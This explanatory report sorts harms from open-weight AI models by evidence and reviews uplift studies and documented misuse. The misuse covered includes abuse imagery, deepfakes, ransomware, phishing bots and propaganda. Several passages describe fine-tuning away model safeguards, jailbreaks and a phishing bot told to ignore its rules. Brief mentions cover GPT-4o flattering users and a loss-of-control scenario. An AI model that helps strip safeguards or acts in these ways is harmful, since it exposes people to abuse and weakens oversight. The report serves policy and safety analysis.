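# Categories of harm from open model weights and the evidence each one needs

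## What is an open-weight release, and what kinds of harm could it cause?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, such as DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, only through a service its developer controls. A developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back, so it must judge the consequences before release. People know far more about some of the possible harms than about others. Users of open image models have already made vast numbers of fake sexual pictures of real people. Nobody has yet started a pandemic with the help of an open model, and people disagree about whether anyone could.

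### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model's parameters are usually called weights. They are numbers, billions of them in a large language model. The model produces text by passing its input through a long series of multiplications and additions, in which the weights determine how much each part of the input counts. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text, and after each round the developer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. The weights end up containing whatever the model has learned, so a person who has them needs little else from the developer to use the model.

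Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) report that training Meta's Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of processor time, or about $6 million at the rental prices of the day. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with an internet connection can copy the finished file, and some well-known image models are small enough to run on a phone.

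Openness comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues describe several levels, starting with models that no outsider can use. Next come models that people can use only inside an application, then models that a customer's own software can query, then models that customers can also adapt through the developer's service. Above these are models whose weights people can download. A few developers also release the training code and data. Most models that people call "open source" come with only the weights. Meta, for example, does not release Llama's training code, and its licence restricts what users may do. Licence terms are a weak barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes that the licence forbids, and argues for watching who can technically get the weights.

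Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change what it does. It takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model, and most of the good and much of the harm that outsiders do with open models starts with it.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, including filters that screen questions and answers, and monitoring that lets a company notice a suspicious customer and close the account. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can leave the filters out. The trained refusals come with the download, but fine-tuning can remove them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands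 of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They write that this works on any model with enough data and effort, so a developer can only hope to make it laborious.

A more promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves an attacker less to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which filtering the data this way resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in which filtering did not help.

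Cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, get past the refusals of both open and closed models. Customers have also used fine-tuning services sold by companies to strip safeguards from closed models. But the developer of a closed model still has the chance to respond after something goes wrong.

### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customizability, the ability to run the model locally, the inability to withdraw access, and weak monitoring.

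Open weights allow broader access, customization and local use, each of which brings both benefits and dangers. Anyone can obtain the weights, including people whom a closed provider would turn away, although many still lack the skill or computing power to use them. Users can compress the model to fit cheaper hardware, remove parts of it or fine-tune it. These changes can produce a model that serves speakers of a minority language or one that never refuses a fraudster. Running the model locally keeps data on the user's own machines, whether that data is a hospital's patient records or a criminal's questions.

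Developers cannot withdraw access to open weights after release, and this mostly adds danger. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and returned to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this case with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops casual users, but determined users find another copy.

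Weak monitoring also mainly adds to the risk of harm, because a developer can't see what people do with a model on a private computer. Companies that host open models for others at least know which models their customers run, so some oversight can remain. But these two properties also have benefits. A published model stays available, so researchers can repeat earlier experiments on it, which they can't do when closed developers retire old models, as they regularly do. The lack of oversight also gives the hospital privacy.

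One of the main benefits of open weights is that more people get a say in what a model may and may not do, instead of one company deciding for everybody. Small firms can build products without paying for training. Researchers can look inside the model, as much safety work requires, and outsiders can find faults that the developer missed. Competition increases, and fewer services depend on the same few systems and fail together. Kapoor and colleagues describe limits to most of these benefits. Open developers rarely see how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve. Some science needs the training data as well as the weights, and open models don't reduce concentration among chip makers.

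The evidence for the benefits is also thinner than their advocates tend to suggest. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, and inferred it from older research on open-source software. In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, part of a 2024 report on open models, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) expected openness to increase both benefits and risks, but declined to say which would be larger.

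### Five categories of harm

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of deliberate misuse, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons. They measured marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. They set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, and they acknowledge that their method does not account for "unknown unknowns". Bengio and colleagues, writing about AI in general, divide risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, such as those on employment. Neither scheme sorts harms by how much anyone can know about them in advance, which matters a great deal because nobody can reverse an open-weight release.

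We can sort harms from open-weight releases by asking whether a user intends the harm, whether anyone can describe its mechanism now, and how severe and permanent it would be. The question about mechanism has more than two answers, because people can describe some harms that today's open models cannot yet cause.

| Category | Does a user intend it? | Can anyone describe the mechanism at release? | Severity |
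|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term misuse | Yes | Yes; people already do it, or could do it now, with released models | Any |
| Foreseeable future misuse | Yes | Yes, but it needs capabilities that open models lack or have only just gained | Any |
| Unspecifiable future harm | Perhaps | No | Any |
| Non-misuse harm | No | Sometimes | Any |
| Existential risk | Perhaps | Sometimes | Human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects |

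The categories overlap, and existential risk overlaps most, since it is a level of severity that misuse or accidents could reach. It still deserves its own row because it needs a different kind of evidence. Society can learn from the first cases of fraud or fake images and change the rules, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so there can never be a record of past cases to use as evidence.

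Harms also move between categories. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. On that evidence, the harm belonged in the foreseeable category. It becomes near-term misuse once open models are good enough at this. A model can reach that point after its release if somebody fine-tunes it well or connects it to better tools, so a judgement made on release day may not hold a year later.

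### One imagined model in all five categories

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can program as well as a good professional and answer laboratory questions as well as a biology graduate student.

Suppose that within days of a release, someone fine-tunes away the model's refusals, and a gang uses the altered copy to write malicious software and fake bank pages. This is near-term misuse. Casper and colleagues cite research that has already identified open-weight variants fine-tuned for malicious tasks, so we know such things happen. The uplift, meaning how much better the gang does with this model than with its earlier tools, is uncertain.

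The foreseeable future misuse involves the model's knowledge of biology. As published, the model can explain a textbook procedure but cannot guide a beginner through the failures of real laboratory work. Someone with better data might later train it to do so. According to NTIA, open weights could matter here because they reach people who could neither build such a model nor jailbreak a closed one, and because altered copies can spread, with instructions, without the developer's knowledge. It is easy to describe how this could lead to a weapon, but much less clear that the model will gain the missing capability, or that a lack of information is what stops attackers today. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the larger obstacles may come after an attacker has the information.

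Meanwhile, a hospital's engineers fine-tune the model to maintain their records software and accidentally weaken its safeguards. Their copy now gives patient data to anyone who asks politely. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests often failed to show the change. Nobody intended the hospital's leak, so it is non-misuse harm. It would still be non-misuse harm if the engineers had downloaded their copy from a stranger who had planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, because the category depends on the user's intent rather than the stranger's.

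No one can give an example of unspecifiable future harm, because any harm we could describe would belong in another category. The closest substitute is a past case. NTIA notes that early supporters of the World Wide Web expected it to bring people together and did not anticipate that it could also make them lonely. Careful testing of browser software in the early 1990s would not have revealed this, because the effect came from how millions of people ended up using the technology in their lives. The imagined model could likewise cause harm in combination with a product or institution that does not exist yet.

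In the example, an existential catastrophe would come about in the same ways as the other harms but be more severe. If the beginner's pathogen killed so many people that civilisation never recovered, the foreseeable misuse would also be an existential catastrophe. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them, could have the same result without a malicious user. Copies of the model, acting as agents that write and execute their own code, would keep running on thousands of machines, and the developer would have no service to switch off. Nothing in the description of this model makes either outcome likely. One of the main disagreements is over how to weigh an outcome that is easy to describe but hard to assign a probability to.

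### The dispute over releases

Open models trail closed ones by months rather than many years, so experience with closed models gives only limited warning of most of these harms. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate that the gap is four to seven months for cyber capabilities, and notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

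China's own position is unsettled. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this to mean that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Earlier that month, China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank citing Reuters. Draft export controls followed in October. They cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempt access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Such rules would restrict downloadable models more than closed ones.

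In the United States the argument is largely between companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two leading closed developers on one side and researchers, start-ups and advocates of open models on the other. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest firms from competitors. Anthropic replied to such criticism that it has never sought a ban and wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The lobbying has continued since, with the Business Software Alliance pressing lawmakers in December to keep open-weight models available (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

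The debate involves commercial interests, but also a real disagreement about evidence. In NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Meta and Microsoft also signed, the companies favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, that standard would allow rules based on near-term misuse and some accidents, but not on harms that have yet to happen.

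## What separates a concrete harm from a speculative one?

The companies behind NVIDIA's letter want protections tied to demonstrated harms, but it is often hard to tell whether a model has done any harm. Suppose an extremist asks an open model how a dangerous virus spreads and gets a correct answer. The extremist could have read the same thing in an encyclopedia. To know whether the release made anything worse, we have to compare the world with the model to the world without it.

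### Six steps for measuring added risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned this comparison into a six-step procedure. They adapted it from threat modelling, which computer-security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Personalised phishing emails, which trick a particular person into giving up money or a password, are a simple example.

The analyst first defines the threat by specifying who would do what, and with what resources. "Cybercrime" is too vague to study, but a low-skilled fraudster using a model to write a thousand tailored emails is specific enough. A state intelligence service would need a separate analysis. The second step is to establish the existing risk, which in this case is how much phishing people already suffer without open models. The third is to list the existing defences. Email providers filter suspicious messages and operating systems warn users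 about malicious downloads, whether a human or a model wrote the email.

The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only after these steps. If the filters catch machine-written emails as easily as human ones, a model that writes them adds little risk. The analyst can also compare the open model with a closed one, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, since users can get round its safeguards too. The fifth step is to ask how easily people could build new defences, perhaps using the same models. Finally, the analyst writes down the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly criminals will adapt.

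Whether a risk counts as marginal depends heavily on the baseline, and NTIA chose a demanding one. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technologies such as search engines, and greater than with open models already in circulation. By this measure, a new model that helps fraudsters no more than last year's open models adds no marginal risk, even if the fraudsters have many victims. NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe models does not by itself make it wise to release another, and concedes that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after the release.

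Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, against the six steps. They found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses and four contained no evidence of marginal risk. Hazell's study of phishing, for example, did not examine whether AI-written emails get past the protections in email services. Musser's study of propaganda showed that models make text cheaper to produce, but left out the cost of spreading it through fake accounts, which is probably larger.

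Thiel and colleagues produced the one complete analysis, which covers computer-generated child sexual abuse material. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums they examined. Most of the generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an open image model. They also reviewed the possible defences and the weaknesses of each.

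The figure of six out of seven comes from a small, hand-picked sample, and a study could be included without comparing open models with anything else. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. Their count shows that evidence was missing in early 2024, not that the risk was low.

### Two worked examples

Kapoor and colleagues also made preliminary analyses of two threats themselves, and reached opposite verdicts.

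In automated vulnerability detection, attackers use software to search other software for flaws they can exploit. Attackers had an advantage long before today's language models, because they need only one flaw while defenders must close them all. They also already had good tools such as fuzzers, which feed software malformed input until something breaks. Defenders use the same tools, build their systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything, and pay outsiders who report bugs.

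Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal cybersecurity risk of open models to be low. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for finding flaws, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. Closed models offered little extra protection, because asking a model to find bugs in code is not in itself misuse, and a company would struggle to tell an attacker from a security engineer. In their test, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both found a recently disclosed flaw when shown the code. Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, since defenders have better access to their own systems. They assumed that defenders would keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not change the balance between attack and defence.

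That verdict is now out of date. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent directs several specialised ones and keeps a running log of their work. Using the open-weight GLM 5.1, as well as closed models, a security researcher found new zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in foundational software. The result shows that an open model can now be used to find such flaws. It is not evidence of malicious use, because the researcher was not a criminal. In a post that accompanied their paper, Kapoor and colleagues had warned that evidence of low marginal risk at the time would not rule out risk later, because the assumptions behind it might change.

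Their other example was fake intimate images of real people, a harm with known victims. People were also making these long before open image models existed, first with Photoshop and later with face-swapping programs, and one Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But Kapoor and colleagues found that open models had made the problem considerably worse. Once someone has fine-tuned a model to depict a particular person, people with no special skill can use it. Developers of closed models can try to block such requests, but users of open models can easily remove the blocks.

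Kapoor and colleagues saw no feasible way to stop the spread of models that run on a laptop. They put more hope in action against models tuned to make non-consensual intimate images and against the distribution of those images, although anonymous platforms and encrypted channels limit what this can achieve. Photoshop could already produce these images, but it took time and skill that most abusers didn't have, so the existence of an older method doesn't settle whether a model adds risk.

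### Three early experiments on biological weapons

The sharpest dispute over baselines concerned biological weapons. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described an experiment at MIT in which 17 people, from novices to biology graduate students, played terrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, the ordinary one and one that outsiders had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training, and could also search the web.

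Participants had to be open about their murderous intentions. The researchers expected a future model with excellent safeguards to refuse such requests, as the ordinary Llama 2 nearly always did, so they used the altered version to show what happens once somebody removes the safeguards. The altered version nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more helpful than the ordinary one. Nobody found everything they needed within one to three hours, though one person came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards.

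The experiment shows that safeguards can be removed cheaply, since making the altered version cost about $200. But it cannot show how much the model helped, because every participant had both the models and the web, so there was no web-only group for comparison. Gopal and colleagues also reported that the altered model could supply every piece of information the participants had missed, but the people who checked this already knew what to ask for.

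They anticipated the objection that the information was already online. They replied that a model saves people the trouble of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. This reply is reasonable, but they could have tested it by including a group with access only to the web.

Gopal and colleagues wrote in their study that avoiding the spread of weights appeared necessary, but the law they proposed would make developers who release weights liable for catastrophes above a certain size and require them to carry insurance. Kapoor and colleagues, who called the study a "cautionary tale", were therefore too harsh when they described its main recommendation as essentially a ban on open models.

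Two studies in early 2024 added the missing comparison group, people working without a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the think tank RAND in which 12 teams of three people planned biological attacks. For each of four imagined attackers, including a doomsday cult, one team used only the internet and two also had a language model. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

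Experts then scored every plan from 1 to 9, once for its biology and once for its practicality. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a plan that failed on one measure could not score well overall. A plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3, not the 5 that an ordinary average would give. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. This difference could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would turn up about 64% of the time if models had no effect. None of the plans was good enough to work.

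However, the exercise had only four internet-only teams, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and Mouton and colleagues thought the teams' make-up had mattered more than access to a model. The result is also hard to apply to open weights. One of the two models refused so many questions that its teams went back to Google, but somebody with an open model could have removed those refusals.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test that was closer to using an altered open model. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions without refusing. Participants completed five written tasks, covering the stages from the first idea to the release of a pathogen,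 and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures and five tasks, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, for instance, the threshold would be 0.001. If OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy, and so made no correction, the difference in accuracy would have been significant. OpenAI also pointed out that these methods guard against false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger may be much worse.

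Kapoor and colleagues were therefore right that neither study found a significant advantage over the internet, but small studies can easily miss a real advantage. All three experiments were also about information, and no participant had to grow a virus. OpenAI found dangerous information so easy to get online that it suspected the main obstacles were laboratory access and expertise. That would fit the rarity of biological attacks. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years.

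These results are also out of date, since the models dated from 2023. By June 2025, OpenAI expected some of its upcoming models to reach its high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). RAND itself published a paper that year arguing that contemporary foundation AI models increase the risk of biological weapons (Brent and McKelvey, 2025).

### Grades of evidence

We can rank evidence about a release by how much we must assume to get from the evidence to the harm. The ranking below is this report's own and runs from the fewest assumptions to the most.

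1. Documented incident: the use of an open model has already caused the harm.
2. Controlled test of the model: the model, or a person using it, can do the harmful task under known conditions.
3. Ability shown in a closed model, plus a measured capability lag: open models will probably be able to do the task after a certain number of months.
4. Argument from mechanism: someone can describe how the harm would come about, but nobody has tested every step.
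5. Bare possibility: nobody can rule the harm out, and nobody can say how it would happen.

A documented incident, such as a fake intimate image of a real person, proves that the harm can happen. It doesn't measure marginal risk, the risk added by releasing the weights, because the culprit might have been able to use another tool. An experiment with a proper comparison group can provide better evidence of what a release adds, but weaker evidence of whether anyone will actually cause the harm.

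Many controlled tests have no human participants and measure only what the model can do. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a test in which the open-weight Kimi K3 tried to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies that ran the evaluation concluded that Kimi K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise ..." if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

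Turning such a score into an expected number of attacks requires further assumptions. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a way to do this for biology, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. The estimate starts from the supposition that AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. A laboratory test might support part of that supposition, but someone still has to estimate how many of those graduates would want to kill people.

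Tests of closed models can give advance warning about open ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as good at narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and about as good at longer ones as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. From these comparisons, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. TechInformed reports that four closed models had already completed the simulated attack that Kimi K3 usually fails to finish, and that the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. If the lag holds, open models should match them within months. But AISI had measured a longer lag, six to ten months, for open models released between January and September 2025, so anyone who planned around that figure would have expected GLM-5.2's abilities later than they arrived. The lag in hacking may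 also be a poor guide to the lag in biology.

Gopal and colleagues argued from mechanism in their conclusion about future models. They had shown that people can remove safeguards, and they assumed that later models would know more and make fewer mistakes. An untested step weakens an argument, but the conclusion may still prove correct. Evidence can also move up the ranking as people test the missing steps, as happened with the search for software flaws.

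Nobody has settled how strong the evidence must be before a developer or government should act. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. The industry letter calls for demonstrated harms, but the same sentence praises benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), so the signatories may also accept test results. OpenAI requires less evidence for biological risks from its own models. In a 2025 blog post quoted by Futurism, it said it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards.

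### Three meanings of "speculative"

People who call a harm speculative may mean that it is unlikely, that nobody has tested for it, or that nobody can describe it, and they don't always say which. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, leave out "speculative AI takeover scenarios" without explaining what they mean by "speculative". The sensible response depends on which meaning is intended.

We should weigh an unlikely harm's probability against its severity. Gopal and colleagues chose the 1918 virus partly because modern populations have some immunity to it, and they put the chance that it would fail to spread at about 95 percent. But if a pandemic would kill a million people, the expected toll of a terrorist releasing the virus would still be 50,000 deaths, which is worth some effort to prevent. The probability needs some basis, however, because someone who makes up a small one and multiplies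 it by an enormous number of deaths can justify almost any restriction.

An untested harm could be likely or unlikely, so the obvious response is to test for it, preferably before the release. In 2023, nobody had measured how much more an uncensored model helps a would-be bioterrorist than the web alone does. Critics of the MIT experiment could fairly say that the extra help was unproven, but they had no grounds yet to call it small. But testing can also spread dangerous knowledge. OpenAI limited its study to 100 people partly because every repetition teaches a new group more about biological threats, so researchers may have good reasons to leave some questions open.

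If nobody can describe a harm, nobody can assign it a probability or choose a task to test. Kapoor and colleagues' procedure can't be used either, because its first step is to name the threat. A developer can still take general precautions. NTIA describes staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually so that problems have time to appear while it can still withhold the weights. But such precautions delay the benefits of a release, and their supporters have to justify the delay when they can't name the harm they hope to prevent.

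## Which misuse of open models is already documented?

The strongest evidence of harm from open models concerns sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. Investigators have also found open models in a few cases of cybercrime, fraud and propaganda, where it is harder to tell how much difference the model made. For each case we can ask whether the model was really open, whether a closed model or an older tool would have worked as well, and what harm followed.

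### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity legally permitted to search for child sexual abuse material online, which it works to remove. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse, a small share of all the abuse material they see. The number of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. About 65 percent of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 percent of criminal videos made without AI.

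The total number of images and videos grew much less than the number of videos. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a page of statistics, gives 15,036 AI-generated images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, about 7,000 of them from 2024. Still images must therefore have fallen by about a third in 2025, to under 4,600, though the totals depend on where analysts look. Developers released several open video models in 2025, and IWF suggests that people who used to make still images may have switched to video. That suggestion rests on what analysts say they have seen, because IWF keeps no records that would confirm it.

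IWF describes open models as "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material. Analysts have seen offenders warn each other against online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine for fear of surveillance, and some forums ban members who try to use these services. Casper and colleagues also describe altered open image models as the most common tools for making such material, but they rely partly on an earlier IWF report, so their account is not fully independent.

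Some offenders make abuse images without an open model. A British court convicted Hugh Nelson in 2024 after he used Daz 3D, a graphics program with an AI function, to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. Open models also let offenders fine-tune a model on pictures of one child and share the result. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 fine-tuned models on a single dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. Offenders had earlier trained models on pictures of a girl whom IWF calls Olivia. She was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties, but people can still make new images of the abuse.

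Police also lose time working out whether the child in an image is real and in danger. It is less certain whether AI material leads people to abuse children in person. IWF cites an anonymous survey in which 37 percent of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. The survey covered abuse material in general, and it can't show whether viewing it led people to seek contact or people already inclined to do so were more likely to view it.

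### Sexual images of adults

Much of the research on adult victims has examined websites where people share image models. On Civitai, the largest of these, users publish small add-on files that make an open model reproduce a particular person's likeness. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. One user had uploaded 975 of them. The researchers also checked about 2,000 variants of real people more closely and found that 96 percent depicted women.

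Not all of these files were for sexual use. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity variants "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude", but they had a reason to hide sexual purposes because Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) provides more direct evidence of demand from Civitai's "bounties", which let users pay others to make content. Of 4,847 bounties from the feature's first 14 months, 323 were for depictions of real people, and some of those were sexually explicit despite the rules.

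For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) spent 41 days in early 2026 collecting posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images of people they choose. They identified 24,105 such images and videos. Using software that estimates which model made a file, they attributed about 42 percent of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, an open video model from Alibaba.

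Non-celebrities made up 55.8 percent of the targets, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Cui and colleagues conclude that abusers increasingly target people they know. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier research focused on MrDeepFakes, a site that allowed only celebrity targets, while the 4chan board had no such rule. Still, the problem now reaches far beyond famous women. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

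One of the best comparisons between open and closed models comes from 2022. OpenAI released the image model DALL-E 2 that April as a closed service, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of chosen individuals at scale. Variants of Stable Diffusion soon became effective tools for doing this. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual content, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off.

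However, the two models differed in their training data as well as their openness. OpenAI reported that it had filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, while Stability AI used web data containing a substantial amount of pornography and some child abuse material. An open model trained on cleaner data might have done much less harm. Kamachee and colleagues blame developers who release weights without filtering the data or adding other safeguards, rather than open release itself.

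They expect video models to follow the same pattern, and they compared ten families of open video models to see which were most popular for sexual content. In three sexual forums on Reddit, Wan accounted for 40 percent of the search results for these models, compared with 16 percent in three ordinary forums. On Civitai, it accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos but also 91 percent of the non-sexual ones, so its lead there mostly reflects its general popularity.

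A closed model can also cause this harm on a large scale if its owner doesn't prevent it. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. However, xAI can still correct its model, unlike Stability AI.

### Cybercrime, fraud and propaganda

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the "first known AI-powered ransomware" (ESET, 2025). Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. ESET named the program PromptLock and found that it used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, running locally, to write malicious code as it ran. The security news site CyberScoop reported that ESET claimed to have found AI ransomware "in the wild", which normally means that criminals are using it.

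The program came from a university research project, not from criminals. By 3 September, researchers at New York University had told ESET that it closely resembled their own prototype. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues had built the prototype to show that language models could carry out a complete attack by themselves. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files, without clearly marking where it came from.

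That article also says that ESET mistook the files for working criminal ransomware, which is unfair to ESET. Before the researchers came forward, iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware* reported ESET's view that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. ESET did not know who had made PromptLock, but it never said that anyone had used it against a victim. PromptLock used an open model but harmed nobody, so it counts as a controlled test of what an open model can do rather than a documented incident.

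Criminals were already using AI for ransomware, but the better-known example involved a closed model. In its coverage of PromptLock, Infosecurity Magazine mentions a criminal who used Anthropic's Claude to develop and distribute ransomware, so attackers can evidently get this kind of help without downloading any weights.

A real attack using an open model became public a month before PromptLock. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described malicious software called LameHug that attackers had emailed to government bodies. The software used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands, then ran them to gather information and documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence.

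Open weights probably didn't make much difference here. The attackers used Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so they gave up the secrecy of running it themselves, and a closed model could probably have done the same job. The commands were also simple enough for a programmer to write in advance. The attack was real, but public accounts don't establish what the attackers stole.

Fraud is harder to trace to a particular model. Criminals advertise chatbots that will write phishing emails and malicious code, often under the name WormGPT. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of them and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other sent its requests to Grok through xAI's service, with added instructions to ignore the usual rules. Customers could therefore buy much the same product built on either an open or a closed model.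 Cato identified the models but not any victims, so we can't estimate from its findings how much money anyone lost.

CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news websites, is one of the clearest cases of open models being used for propaganda. Recorded Future, a company that tracks such operations, reported in September 2025 that the network was writing articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. Open weights gave the operators some protection. A closed model could write similar articles, but its developer could notice the pattern and close the account. Recorded Future counted at least 200 new CopyCop websites that year, though that is weak evidence of how many people read or believed them.

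### Why the counts are unreliable

Hawkins and colleagues could count downloads but not the images people made with the models, because nobody monitors local use. One download might lead to thousands of images or none. Online use may also leave little trace. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, describes services that host uncensored models and advertise that they keep no logs.

Another reason IWF's totals are probably too low is that its analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this. As fakes become more realistic, analysts will classify more of them as photographs, so the official count could fall while the real number rises. Offenders also exchange images and models over encrypted networks that IWF can't see.

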